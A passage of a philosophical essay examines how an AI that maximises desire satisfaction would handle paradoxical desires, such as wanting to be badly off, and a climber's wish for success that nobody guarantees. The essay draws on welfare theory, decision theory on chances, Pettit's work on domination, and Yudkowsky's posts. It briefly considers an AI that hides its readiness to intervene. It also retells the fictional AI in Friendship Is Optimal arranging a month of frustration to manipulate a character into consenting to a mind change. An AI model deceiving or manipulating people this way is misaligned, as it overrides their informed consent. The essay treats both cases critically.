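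Skow also has to say that nobody can have certain desires. Suppose the man's desire is completely satisfied if his welfare is negative, and not at all otherwise. If he is badly off, he gets the full 10 points and rises to 4. If he isn't, he gets nothing and falls to −6. This sharp cut-off desire brings the contradiction back. Pythagoras's wish for fewer than ten looks like a sharp cut-off desire too.

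The self-loathing man might insist that his desire is of this kind, because only learning that his welfare was negative would satisfy him, and it would satisfy him completely. Skow replies that this is only evidence about how satisfied the man would feel. A desire can be satisfied without the person feeling anything, so he can't discover by introspection how the degree of satisfaction varies with his welfare. This reply is reasonable, but it means Skow also relies partly on his theory to decide which desires are possible, although he has fewer to rule out. For people who don't believe in partial satisfaction, he offers a variant with the same mathematics, in which a desire is either satisfied or not, but a person is better off the closer his desires are to being satisfied.

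The solution is less helpful for someone whose only desire is to be well off. It is always consistent for her welfare and degree of satisfaction to both be zero, but other answers may be consistent too. With an intensity of 10 and a steep line like the one above, reversed so that she is completely satisfied at a welfare of 2 or above, her welfare could consistently be 10, 0 or −10, and an AI would have no way to tell which.

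### Saying that there is no definite answer

According to Jerzak, Mal and Ben's case leaves three options. We can say that they can't both have the desires they seem to have, which he has already argued against. We can deny that getting what you want means what you wanted is true. Or we can revise the rules of logic.

The principle about getting what you want has apparent exceptions. If John wants a beer and someone gives him a poisoned one, he drinks a beer but doesn't seem to get what he wanted. Jerzak thinks the principle still holds for a person's strongest desire. If John said he wanted a beer most of all, and then complained about the poison, we could reply that he must have most wanted an unpoisoned beer. The contradiction between Mal and Ben needs only this restricted principle.

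Jerzak therefore revises logic. On his view, it is indeterminate whether Mal gets what she wants, and the same goes for Ben. It is still true that Mal's desire is satisfied exactly when Ben's is frustrated, and that Ben's is satisfied exactly when Mal's is satisfied. But we can't suppose that Mal gets what she wants, derive a contradiction, and conclude that she doesn't, because that way of arguing is unreliable when a claim might be neither determinately true nor determinately false.

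The same change deals with the liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence isn't true". Jerzak regards this as the main advantage of his approach. People who keep ordinary logic have to deny a principle about truth to solve the liar paradox, and something else about desire to deal with Mal and Ben.

Bradley doubts that solutions to the liar paradox will help with the paradox about welfare. Some of those solutions depend on a flaw in the liar sentence, for example that it implicitly asserts its own truth and so contradicts itself. The wish to be badly off doesn't implicitly include a wish to be well off, so this explanation wouldn't work for it. Jerzak's solution avoids this objection because it doesn't require the desire to be flawed.

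Jerzak's paper isn't about welfare, but if we apply his view to the man at −6, it is indeterminate whether the man's wish is satisfied, and therefore whether his welfare is 4 or −16. This improves on a theory on which he is badly off if and only if he isn't, because it avoids the contradiction. But a maximising AI needs to determine how well off he is, and Jerzak's view implies that there is no definite fact about this.

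Degrees of satisfaction would also give a definite answer for Mal and Ben. If Mal's desire is satisfied exactly as much as Ben's is frustrated, and Ben's is satisfied exactly as much as Mal's, both are satisfied to degree zero. So someone who accepts Skow's degrees doesn't seem to need a new logic for this case, unless Mal's or Ben's desire has a sharp cut-off.

### Treating only aversions as bad

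On the simple theory, failing to satisfy a desire lowers a person's well-being by as much as satisfying it would have raised it. Pallies (2022), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, argues that this can't be right for all desires. He would love to be on television, but isn't much bothered that he probably never will be. He would hate to be covered in ants, but gets very little out of being free of them. If the two desires are equally strong, the simple theory has to treat them alike. It's implausible that satisfying such a desire adds a lot, because people could then make themselves much better off by dreading unlikely disasters that never happen. It's also implausible that frustrating one takes away a lot, because people who enjoy daydreaming about fame would then be much worse off for it.

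Pallies therefore separates attraction from aversion. Getting what attracts us is good for us, and getting what we are averse to is bad for us. Not getting what attracts us isn't bad in itself.

Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, gives the example of Jason, who has intensely wanted to be an architect all his life but realises he has no talent for it. This seems bad for him if it bothers him. But if he is at peace with it and finds other things to do, he seems only to have missed a benefit. Desire theorists usually think that nothing can be good for a person unless he has a positive attitude towards it, and Kelley argues that they should likewise think that nothing can be bad for him unless he has a negative attitude towards it.

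Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, tentatively reaches the same conclusion, although he thinks the older view is more plausible than its critics allow. If you want sunshine and it is cloudy, you seem worse off than if you didn't care about the weather. One natural explanation is that the frustrated desire is bad for you.

This view changes the arithmetic of the contradiction. As before, let $F$ be the net score of everything else and $d$ the intensity of the man's desire to be badly off. Not satisfying that desire now costs him nothing, so his welfare level is $F + d$ if it is satisfied and $F$ if it isn't:

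$$F < -d: \quad \text{the desire is satisfied, and } W = F + d$$

$$F \geq 0: \quad \text{the desire is not satisfied, and } W = F$$

$$-d \leq F < 0: \quad \text{contradiction}$$

The range of $F$ that leads to a contradiction is now half as wide as on the simple theory, where it ran from $-d$ up to $d$. This helps a person whose only desire is to be badly off. His $F$ is 0, so he doesn't get his wish, his welfare level is 0, and there is no contradiction. It doesn't help the man at −6. If his wish is satisfied, his welfare level is 4, so he isn't badly off and his wish isn't satisfied. If his wish isn't satisfied, his level is −6, so he is badly off and his wish is satisfied.

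However, it is now harder to get to −6. In Skow's example, the man is at −6 because he has little of the beer, peanuts and warm weather that he wants. If only aversions count against him, going without these things leaves him at zero or above. To put him at −6, we have to suppose that he is averse to being thirsty, hungry or cold, which is easy enough to imagine.

The man might also feel aversion to being anything other than badly off, which seems a natural way to describe self-loathing. Suppose this aversion has an intensity of 10. If he is badly off, it costs him nothing and he is at $F$. If he isn't badly off, he is at $F - 10$. This is consistent if $F$ is below 0 or at least 10, and contradictory in between. An $F$ of −6 is then no problem, but an $F$ of 0 is. If he has both the attraction and the aversion, the original range returns:

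| His attitude, with an intensity of 10 | Contradiction when the rest of his life is worth |
|---|---|
| Wants to be badly off (simple theory) | −10 up to 10 |
| Attracted to being badly off | −10 up to 0 |
| Averse to not being badly off | 0 up to 10 |
| Both attracted and averse | −10 up to 10 |

Pallies thinks desires typically involve both attraction and aversion, so many people who want to be badly off would probably be in the last row. The view may well be right about ants and television, but it does little to remove the contradiction.

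There is also a problem with the view itself. Fanciullo, in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, argues that it can't explain why disappointment is bad. If only getting what we are averse to is bad for us, disappointment must be bad because we are averse to it. When we are disappointed, we know it, so we know that we are getting something we are averse to. According to Fanciullo, this awareness produces anxiety, which is also bad, so we must be averse to it too, and that produces more anxiety, and so on without end. But someone who learns that her pizza isn't coming usually just feels disappointed. The argument depends on his claim that this awareness always produces anxiety, and a defender of the view might reply that it sometimes produces only dislike.

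### What an AI would do with each answer

In the earlier example, an AI could make the guilty worker's job a little less dull, raising the score of his other desires from −18 to −6. The table gives his welfare level before and after this change on each proposal, with his wish to be badly off still at an intensity of 10. It assumes that the ordinary things he wants are also the ones he judges good for him, that his negative scores come from aversions where the theory requires it, and that he is attracted to being badly off but not averse to the alternative.

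| Proposal | Job as it is | Less dull job |
|---|---|---|
| Simple theory | −8 | Contradiction |
| He doesn't really want to be badly off | −18 | −6 |
| Ignore second-order or unworthy desires | −18 | −6 |
| Ban desires about a whole life | −8 | Contradiction |
| Count only coherent judgements | −18 | −6 |
| Degrees of satisfaction, with $M$ at 20 | −12 | −4 |
| Revise logic | −8 | Indeterminate |
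| Treat only aversions as bad | −8 | Contradiction |

If he doesn't really want to be badly off, the AI would also have to count whatever he wants instead. Otherwise, every proposal that gives two numbers favours the less dull job. All of them except Skow's do so by giving the man's wish no weight, so an AI that used one of those would treat him exactly like a worker who had never felt guilty.

The difference matters when the AI has to choose whom to help. Suppose it can either improve his job or raise another person's welfare by 10 points. If the AI ignores his wish, improving his job is worth 12 points, so it should help him. On Skow's theory with $M$ at 20, improving his job takes away some of the misery he wants, so it is worth only 8 points and the AI should help her.

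If $M$ is 100, however, improving his job is worth about 10.9 points, and the AI should help him. Skow can show that his theory is consistent without choosing a value of $M$, or even a straight line. But whoever builds the AI has to choose, and Skow's theory doesn't determine which choice is correct.

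## Wanting satisfaction that is not guaranteed

Few people want to be badly off, but many would probably share the climber's wish for a success that nobody had settled in advance. This wish isn't about her welfare level, so it doesn't lead to the paradox of desire. It is still difficult because it concerns what could have happened as well as what does happen.

Two of her climbs could go exactly the same way, except that on one an AI would have carried her up if she had failed. Only the climb without that backup satisfies her wish for no guarantee.

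### What an AI can't guarantee

Let $g$ be the claim that she reaches the summit, and let $G$ be the claim that the AI guarantees $g$. She wants $g$ to be true and $G$ to be false. A short proof shows that no AI can guarantee both:

- Suppose an AI guarantees everything she wants.
- She wants $g$, so the AI guarantees $g$, and $G$ is true.
- But she wants $G$ to be false, so $G$ being true frustrates one of her desires.
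- The AI therefore hasn't guaranteed everything she wants.

The proof holds however capable the AI is, but it only concerns guarantees. The AI can commit to not lifting her, which guarantees her second wish and leaves open whether she reaches the summit. If she does reach it, she has everything she wanted. So the aim "satisfy values as far as possible" meets the reachability condition, even though "guarantee every value" fails it.

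Her two desires can both come true, unlike the desires to spend tonight in Paris and to spend it in Rome, but nobody can guarantee her that they will.

She might fail if the AI holds back. Suppose she wants to reach the summit with an intensity of 8 and wants success not to be guaranteed with an intensity of 3. On the simple theory, a guaranteed success scores 8 − 3 = 5. If the AI holds back, success scores 8 + 3 = 11 and failure scores −8 + 3 = −5. With a chance $p$ of succeeding, the expected score is $16p - 5$, which is higher than 5 only if $p$ is above 0.625. If the two desires were equally strong, the AI should hold back as long as she had any chance of succeeding.

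A stranger case is a person who wants none of her wishes to be guaranteed to come true, including this one. If an AI always held back from guaranteeing her other wishes, it would guarantee this one and so frustrate it. It could instead use a random device that makes it hold back 99 times in 100. Whenever it held back, this wish would come true without being guaranteed. But 999 times in 1,000 would be better, and 9,999 in 10,000 even better, so the AI has no best policy. It could still sensibly pick one of these policies. It also seems unlikely that anyone has this wish.

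### How much risk to leave

If the climber's wish is strictly that success not be guaranteed, the AI could train her so well, and choose her equipment and the weather for her climb so carefully, that her chance of success rose to 0.999. She could still fail through bad luck, so success wouldn't quite be guaranteed, and by the sum above this would be the better choice. But many people who say they want no guarantee would feel cheated, because they want a real risk of failing.

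Suppose that a chance $p$ of success is worth $10p$ to her, and that real risk adds $20p(1-p)$. The second term is zero when success or failure is certain, and highest when the odds are even. The total is

$$V(p) = 10p + 20p(1-p) = 11.25 - 20(p - 0.75)^2$$

| Chance of success | Worth of the chance | Worth of the risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
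| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The total is highest when $p$ is 0.75, so an AI that maximised it would leave her a one-in-four chance of failure. If she were so good that the north face gave her a chance of 0.95, it would suggest a harder face. (She might resent having an AI choose her odds, which is a separate worry.)

The AI doesn't need to be very precise. If it misses the best chance of success by 0.1 in either direction, she is only 0.2 worse off, whereas she is 1.25 worse off if it makes success certain.

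The weight on risk matters more. If we replace the 20 with $k$, the best chance of success is $0.5 + 5/k$ when $k$ is above 10, and 1 otherwise. The AI should therefore leave about a one-in-twelve chance of failure when $k$ is 12, but none when $k$ is 9, even though she still places some value on risk. The best chance under this formula is never below one half, so someone who likes long odds would need a different formula.

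### Why chances have to be part of what she ranks

Standard decision theory can't represent this climber if the only outcomes are success and failure. On that theory, the value of a gamble is its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(p) = p\,u(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{failure})$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so it is either flat or highest at one end. No choice of utilities for success and failure can therefore make 0.75 the single best chance. Ranking whole histories doesn't help unless the histories include the chances, because a successful climb might consist of the same events whether her chance was 0.75 or 1.

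Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) argue in *How Valuable are Chances?* that a rational person can care about chances for their own sake. (This is Richard Bradley, not the Ben Bradley who wrote about the paradox of desire.) One of their examples is Ann, an experienced mountaineer who strongly prefers to avoid death and injury but sees little worth in a climb that carries no risk of them. She also thinks it foolish to climb when the risk is too high, so she prefers a range of risk in between.

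Another of their examples is Bob, whose father has a spare watch and plans to give it to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't particularly want the watch, but the plan outrages him. His father tosses a coin for it instead, and Bob is content. He would much rather lose a fair toss than never have a chance at the watch.

Ann and Bob both violate what Stefánsson and Bradley call Chance Neutrality, the principle that once you know whether something happened, it shouldn't matter to you how likely it was. They prove that this principle leads back to the straight line. Let $L$ be a gamble that gives each outcome $A_i$ a chance $\alpha_i$. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of $L$ is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by how strongly the person expects each one:

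$$V(L) = \sum_i V(A_i \text{ and } L)\,P(A_i \mid L)$$

Chance Neutrality lets us replace $V(A_i \text{ and } L)$ with $V(A_i)$. The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, roughly that you should expect something to the same degree as its known chance, lets us replace $P(A_i \mid L)$ with $\alpha_i$. The result is

$$V(L) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,V(A_i)$$

which is expected utility again. Stefánsson and Bradley call this Linearity.

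Anyone who rejects Linearity must therefore reject one of the two principles. Stefánsson and Bradley keep the Principal Principle, because someone who violates it can end up choosing a 0.2 chance of a prize over a 0.3 chance of the same prize. They argue against requiring Linearity using a theorem of the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$110, however rich she was. Given Linearity, she must also turn down an even chance of losing \$1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. A cautious person could surely take the second bet without being irrational, so they conclude that rationality requires neither Linearity nor Chance Neutrality.

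Ann, the climber, is a more unusual case than Rabin's cautious gambler. Some theories explain the gambler by letting people give extra weight to bad outcomes, but those theories still rule out preferring a 0.75 chance of a prize to the certainty of it. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that Ann seems to break even this weak rule, but reply that she follows it once we count the chances among the things she cares about.

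We can do the same for the climber if a success that had a chance $p$ is worth $10 + 20(1-p)$ to her and a failure is worth nothing. A success at 0.75 is then worth 15, a certain success is worth 10, and the expected value of trying at 0.75 is 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, as before. So she is maximising an ordinary average after all, as long as the description of each outcome includes how likely it was.

Stefánsson and Bradley argue that Ann values risk itself, not only the excitement, pride and respect that come with it. They say that she would think much less of a simulated climb that was just as exciting, and that she is proud of controlling her fear because she values facing real risks. If she valued only the excitement, pride and respect, an AI might find a way to give her those while making sure that she succeeded.

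We could also try to save Chance Neutrality with John Broome's strategy of describing outcomes more finely, by saying that Ann prefers conquering a worthwhile mountain to conquering a worthless one. But the risk is what makes one mountain worthwhile to her, so this description still refers to chances implicitly.

Stefánsson and Bradley reject Linearity for objective chances but not for a person's own uncertainty. This matters for an AI that is unsure about a route, because its uncertainty doesn't give the climber the risk she wants. Suppose the AI thinks a new route is equally likely to give her a chance of 0.5 or a chance of 1. Each is worth 10 to her, so the route is worth 10, whereas a route with an objective chance of 0.75 would be worth 11.25.

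Richard Bradley (2015), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, suggests that chances may have diminishing marginal utility, so that each increase in the chance of a good is worth less than the one before. The climber is an extreme case, because raising her chance from 0 to 0.25 adds 6.25, but raising it from 0.75 to 1 takes away 1.25.

### Stepping in, being able to, and knowing

A climber who says she wants no AI involved in her success might object if an AI steps in, if it is merely able to step in, or if it knows beforehand how her climb will end. An AI can address some of these objections more easily than others.

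If she objects only to the AI stepping in, it can stay out of her way. But she may also care whether it would have stepped in under other circumstances. Pettit (2018) argues in *Restating the claims* that many of the goods people give one another depend in this way on what the giver would have done in other circumstances. If you are honest with me, you tell me the truth today and would also have told it under various other circumstances, including very improbable ones.

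Pettit thinks that whether we should care about improbable cases depends on what the danger is. We get vaccinated against a virus to make harm less probable. When the danger comes from another person's will, we want security, and are glad of the law's protection even if everyone around us means well. The climber needs the AI's restraint to be secure in this way, especially when she is failing and it could easily help. This is compatible with her wish for no guarantee, because the guarantee she doesn't want is of her own success.

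Her wish that the AI not even be able to lift her resembles Pettit's idea that freedom means having no master. His example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Pettit imagines her husband, Torvald, as devoted to her and with no wish to dominate her, but the law gives him power over her. She reads and wears what she likes only because he lets her, so in Pettit's view she isn't free. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes the Roman version of the idea, in which a slave is unfree however much the master allows.

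An AI that could carry the climber to the top at any moment has a similar power over her climb, since she can get there by herself only if the AI lets her. Pettit counts removing an option as interference, and carrying her would remove that option.

Pettit usually proposes constraining the powerful by law so that they can't interfere with impunity, rather than making them too weak to do so. A climber who objects to having a master might therefore be satisfied with an AI that could lift her only at her request. But that wouldn't satisfy a climber who wants rescue to be impossible, because she would know throughout the climb that she could ask for it. To satisfy her, the AI would have to give up its means of reaching the mountain.

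Niko Kolodny has challenged how much importance Pettit's tradition gives this kind of freedom in deciding what the law and the state should do. The climber's case doesn't depend on who is right. On a desire theory, her wish counts because she has it, whether or not she would be less free with the AI nearby.

Foreseeing an outcome is different from controlling it. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine a perfectly reliable oracle who tells you that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads and that it will in fact land heads. You should then be certain of heads, but the chance is still 0.5. Likewise, an AI that foresees the climber's success hasn't made it more likely, because if she had been going to slip, the AI would have foreseen that instead.

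Knowledge does become a guarantee if the AI acts on it. Suppose it knows how the climber would do on each of a hundred routes and sends her up one that she will complete. It doesn't help her climb, but it has ensured her success, because it would have chosen another route if she were going to fail on that one. To avoid this, the AI could estimate her odds without working out the result. That would also satisfy a climber who objects to the AI knowing the result, as long as she doesn't mind it knowing her odds.

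### When aiming at something defeats it

Even an AI that only estimates her odds is still aiming, among other things, at her success, and some goods can't be achieved by aiming at them. Jon Elster calls these goods "states that are essentially by-products" in the chapter of that name in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He defines them as mental and social states that can come about only as by-products of actions taken for other ends. Spontaneity is one of his examples, since trying to be spontaneous prevents it.

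An unguaranteed success isn't quite a state of this kind. The AI can make one more likely, for example by teaching her to read the weather, and the success still counts when it comes. The AI's attempt defeats itself only if it guarantees the success. But if she wanted a success that nobody else had aimed at, the AI could respect that wish only by not aiming at her success.

Whether such an aim succeeds can depend on who has it. I can't make myself spontaneous by trying, but a friend might manage it by turning up unannounced with a picnic. Elster also discusses self-defeating attempts to produce such states in other people, including commands and behaviour meant to impress. A command to be spontaneous fails because the person who obeys it has to try. My friend avoids this problem because I don't have to adopt her aim or even know about it.

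The same issue arises with the paradox of hedonism, in which wanting only pleasure gets in the way of having it. Dietz considers three explanations in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism* (2018), which have different implications for an AI that pursues pleasure on someone's behalf.

One explanation is that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. For instance, they overestimate how much extra income will help and underestimate how much a long commute will bother them. An AI that predicted better could succeed where they fail. Another explanation is that the greatest pleasures come from goods such as friendship, which someone who acts only for her own pleasure may be unable to have. An AI that aims at a person's pleasure doesn't make her selfish, so this problem wouldn't stop it from succeeding either.

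Dietz's own explanation is harder to avoid. He suggests that to be pleased, you must want something for its own sake and believe that you have it. A woman who wants to run can start running, see that she is running, and be pleased. A woman who wants only pleasure has to believe that she is or will be pleased, which will be true only if she believes it. If she is rational and well informed, she has no independent evidence for this belief, so she never forms it and is never pleased.

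Having someone else aim at her pleasure doesn't necessarily help. Dietz imagines two people who each want only the other's pleasure. Each can be pleased only if the other is, so neither has any independent reason to believe the other will be, and both are stuck. At least one of them needs to want something else. The climber wants something else, the mountain, so an AI that aims at her satisfaction avoids this circularity.

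It might put her in one, though, if it taught her to share its aim. Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, extends the problem from pleasure to desire satisfaction. A person who wants only to have her desires satisfied has no other desires to satisfy. He argues that a rational person stops wanting a thing for its own sake once she believes it isn't desirable. So if an AI convinced the climber that only satisfaction was desirable in itself, she would, if rational, lose her desire for the summit.

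Dietz's solution is that the thing a climber wants is itself what is good for her, and that it is good because she wants it. If she believes this, she can go on wanting the summit for its own sake. The AI can keep track of whether her desires are satisfied while she thinks about the climb.

Deception can sometimes produce a result that aiming for it openly can't. Dietz compares the person who wants only pleasure with Miranda, a sick woman who takes a placebo and will recover only if she believes that she will. She can't rationally believe this if she knows how the pill works, but she might recover if she thinks it contains a drug. An AI could similarly give the climber all the nerves of a risky climb by hiding that it would step in. This wouldn't satisfy her wish for no guarantee, because she wants there to be no guarantee, not just to be unaware of one.

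## The worry that an AI's challenges would be a rigged game

An AI could leave the climber a real one-in-four chance of failing, hide nothing from her, and still spoil the climb. She might object that it chose her odds, and that it chose them because they would suit her best. We can call her objection the rigged game argument:

- The AI sets how difficult her challenges are.
- It sets the difficulty so that her values come out satisfied.
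- A struggle whose outcome somebody arranged is not the struggle she valued.
- So the AI satisfies only an imitation of her value.

The argument doesn't work as it stands, because arranging for the climber's values to be satisfied isn't the same as arranging how her struggle ends. A casino sets the odds at roulette without deciding where the ball lands. If she values a real chance of failing, the AI can satisfy that value by giving her a climb she might fail.

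The third premise also counts against the second. If she doesn't value an arranged struggle, arranging one leaves her value unsatisfied, and an AI that understood her wouldn't do it. So the argument may show only that rigging her climbs is a bad way to satisfy her. To show that there is no good way, we would have to add that an AI this capable can't avoid deciding how her struggles end, even when it leaves her alone. That is a much stronger claim, and the stories that make people worry about rigged games don't establish it.

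### Three stories about arranged lives

In "A Nice Place to Visit", a 1960 episode of *The Twilight Zone*, a police officer shoots a robber named Rocky Valentine. Rocky wakes up apparently unhurt, and a genial man called Pip offers him anything he wants. Rocky concludes that he is in heaven. He wins every bet at the casino, and within a month he is bored. He tries pool, wins without effort there too, and breaks his cue in anger. When he asks for a challenge he might lose, Pip offers to arrange for him to lose at the casino once in a while. Rocky refuses, because he would know the losses were arranged. Finally he asks to go to "the other place", and Pip tells him he is already there.

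A loss that Pip arranges is just as rigged as a win. Rocky wants a result that nobody has decided beforehand. Pip could presumably give him that by leaving the dice alone, but he never offers to, which makes sense because he is running a hell. An AI that aimed to satisfy Rocky rather than torment him would have a reason to make the offer.

The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 story by Iceman, has the opposite aim. Its programmer builds it to run an online game based on a *My Little Pony* cartoon, and gives it one drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". It persuades most of humanity to upload their minds into the game, where it designs worlds around them. According to the story's page on TV Tropes, a fan wiki, a player named David begins a romance with a pony called Butterscotch after he stands up for her against bullies. Since the AI runs the game, it presumably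 put the bullies there for him to stand up to.

The AI seems to handle some of David's other values well. It gives new arrivals immediate control of their pony bodies, but it makes David learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values learning it that way. His learning seems real enough, even though the AI chose to require it.

The AI treats Lars, another character, much worse. He has a terrible first month as a pony, then learns that the AI could have changed his mind so that he enjoyed it, but only with his consent. He asks why it didn't set things up so that he would want the change, and realises that it has just done so. The AI arranged a month of frustration that Lars didn't value to get him to agree to the change.

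The rigged game argument applies to any AI that can arrange people's lives and does so to satisfy them, however the AI works inside. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), by the story's author, argues that no AI like the one in the story existed, because none maximised a formal goal in the way the story imagines, but the rigged game argument doesn't require such a goal.

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a human government, not an AI, keeps people content by conditioning them from birth and supplying a pleasant drug. A young man from outside, known as the Savage, argues with one of its rulers, Mustapha Mond. Mond explains that a monthly treatment floods people's bodies with adrenaline and reproduces the physical effects of fear and rage without the inconveniences. The Savage says he likes the inconveniences. He wants poetry, real danger, freedom and goodness, and when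 Mond tells him he is claiming the right to be unhappy, he agrees.

The Savage wants several things that he can't have without risking unhappiness, but he isn't asking to be unhappy, so he resembles the climber more than the self-loathing man who wants to be badly off. Mond is also frank with him about how the society works, and the Savage still doesn't want to live in it.

### Four complaints that the stories run together

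David doesn't know who arranged for the bullies, so he could complain of deception. He could also complain that little is at stake, since a pony who dies in the game only feels some pain and goes to the hospital. Rocky's complaint is that the result doesn't depend on him, because he wins at pool however he plays. Both of them are also in someone else's power, and they might object to that even if Pip and the AI never interfered.

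People sometimes propose one remedy for all of this, such as telling the player everything. But each remedy answers some complaints and leaves others untouched:

| Complaint | Tell her everything | Fix the rules beforehand | Make losses permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is deceived | Answers it | Only if she knows the rules | No |
| Nothing is at stake | No | No | Answers it |
| The result doesn't depend on her | No | Answers it, if the rules reward what she does | No |
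| She is in the AI's power | No | Only if the AI can't change them | No |

Telling the climber everything may also ruin the game. Pip was honest about what he was offering, and Rocky turned it down for that reason. But golfers of unequal ability still enjoy matches played with handicaps that everyone knows about. So disclosure is a useful test. If the climber would no longer be satisfied with an arrangement once she knew about it, it probably doesn't give her what she wants.

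How people feel about a challenge is a poor guide to whether an AI has adjusted it for them. Alena Denisova and Paul Cairns (2015) falsely told players that a game contained an AI that adapted to them, and the players reported feeling more immersed. This suggests that some people like the idea of a game that adjusts to them, but we can't infer from it whether they would want the same in a climb they had trained for, or in their lives generally.

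Permanent losses can take away more value than real stakes add. Suppose real stakes add 5 to the value of a climb for a climber, but she risks losing a finger, which would subtract 40. The stakes are worth having only if her chance of losing the finger is below 5/40, or one in eight. But a loss can be permanent without being an injury. A chess player who loses the final of a one-time tournament will never get to win it. An AI can leave many such losses in place without letting anyone be physically harmed.

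### How much of a result is hers

The complaint that a result doesn't depend on the player is hardest to make precise when the helper can predict what the player will do. Yudkowsky discusses this in *Free to Optimize*, which belongs to the same series of posts as *High Challenge*. He imagines an AI that wants you to make at least \$1,000,000. It predicts that you will make \$999,750 on your own, so it gives you \$250 and leaves. You then work as hard as you would have without the gift, and it is unclear how much of the million is your own doing.

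One answer is that you made 99.975% of it. The other is that your work made no difference, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and handed you the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives you a flat \$1,000,000 and leaves you to earn what you can on top. If $x$ is what you would earn, the totals are

$$\text{topping up: } \max(x,\ 1{,}000{,}000) \qquad \text{flat gift: } x + 1{,}000{,}000$$

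The table works these out for three levels of effort:

| You would earn | No AI | AI tops you up | AI gives a flat million |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$0 | \$0 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| \$500,000 | \$500,000 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,500,000 |
| \$999,750 | \$999,750 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,999,750 |

With topping up, your total is the same whatever you earn below a million, whereas with the flat gift every dollar you earn adds to it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the defender of the second answer concludes that the flat gift helps you more but constrains your destiny less.

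The defender of the first answer can fairly reply that once the AI has given you \$250 and gone, you would end up with only \$250 if you stopped working. The claim that you would have had a million anyway assumes that your decision to work affects what the AI did before you started. Some philosophers accept this kind of reasoning in Newcomb's Problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, according to what it foresaw you would choose. They treat the box's contents as depending on your choice, although the predictor acted first. Yudkowsky is one of them, so he can hardly object to the same reasoning here.

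A further difficulty is that you wouldn't mind getting \$250 from an AI that could only ever afford \$250. So whether you have a complaint seems to depend on how the AI reached its decision, not on what it did. Yudkowsky responds that people do care about this, and that an AI should respect the desire "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent", even if that seems unreasonable and hard on an AI that is trying to help. He adds that an AI that hadn't been aiming at exactly a million probably wouldn't have handed over exactly \$250.

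A reader of *Free to Optimize* put it more simply, saying that you care about what the AI would have done if you had worked harder or less hard. Another added that the difference in results should be proportional to the difference in what you did. This seems right, and it removes most of the mystery. The climber already cares about what would have happened if she had failed, because she wants it to be true that no one would have rescued her. Wanting her efforts to count is the same kind of wish, and an AI can satisfy it by choosing a policy under which they do.

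This description also explains why the size of a gift doesn't determine whether your work makes a difference. Suppose an AI gives you the flat million only because it wants you to end up with exactly \$1,999,750. You would get the same amount from it as before, but if you were going to earn less, it would give you more, so your work would again make no difference to the total.

One reader thought that topping up leaves plenty up to you. If you pursue wealth, the AI gives you little and you earn your riches, and if you do nothing, it gives you a fortune and you live in idleness. You end up with the same amount either way, but the lives are very different. This might be enough for someone who wants to be rich by her own work, but it wouldn't be for someone who also wants ending up poor to be possible, which is no stranger a wish than the climber's.

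Another reader pointed out that we should measure the AI's help against what you would have earned without it, which is \$999,750. That is correct, but how much the AI helped and how much depended on you are separate questions. For example, a loan of a few hundred pounds from a mother who would have paid for anything can matter more than a large inheritance that comes with no further help.

Yudkowsky also worries about help that takes away the motive to try. He mentions children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who could still do things for themselves but have little reason to. Lying to people about how reliable the help is might restore the motive, but he rejects this because people want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe they do. He would also rather change people's surroundings than alter the people themselves to stop them from relaxing when help is near.

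### Rules that don't bend for the player

It may seem unfair to hold an AI to this standard, since people accept challenges whether a designer set the difficulty or it arose naturally. Nobody thinks chess is rigged because somebody decided how the knight should move, and a climber doesn't feel cheated by a north face that is steep for reasons unrelated to her.

Neither case is quite like the AI's, because nature has no aims and the people who shaped chess had no particular player in mind. The comparison works better for an AI that sets the rules in advance and leaves them alone than for one that adjusts the results during play. Suppose practice raises a player's chance of winning a game with fixed rules from 0.4 to 0.7. If the AI instead makes her opponents stronger whenever she improves and weaker whenever she slips, her chance stays at 0.5 however much she practises.

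The AI that keeps the climber's odds at three in four might seem to be rigging the game, because it suggests harder mountains as she improves and she fails just as often as before. But she can see that she is getting up harder mountains. Chess clubs often match players of similar strength, which keeps most people near an even score, and the players don't feel cheated because their opponents get better as they do. Adjusting the difficulty is much more objectionable if the AI does it secretly halfway up, for example by calming the wind when she tires, because her climb would then look harder than it was.

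Yudkowsky favours fixed rules. In *Free to Optimize*, he explains that courts follow precedent partly to make the law predictable, so that people can plan around it. An AI might help people in the same way. He writes that people would pray to a helper that resembled a god, whereas they learn how gravity works and build wings because they know it won't adapt to them. He suggests giving people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to use for their own purposes, and not meddling beyond that.

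A reader made a similar point about welfare payments. He would much rather have a fixed amount for a fixed number of weeks than have an official decide, case by case, how much he deserved or how much would improve him. The official might well be kinder in a particular case, but the reader would have to keep thinking about the official.

Some readers doubted that fixed rules would be enough. One thought that the rules we would want might be so complicated that following them would be like dealing with an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that people wouldn't need to understand the process that produced the rules as long as they could understand the rules themselves, and that an AI that understood people could aim for such rules.

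Another reader raised what seems to be the more serious problem, that an AI much better than we are at foreseeing consequences would still determine what we do. It could settle the outcome by choosing the rules, much as it could settle the climber's by choosing the route, without altering the mountain. The rigged game argument depends on this strong claim.

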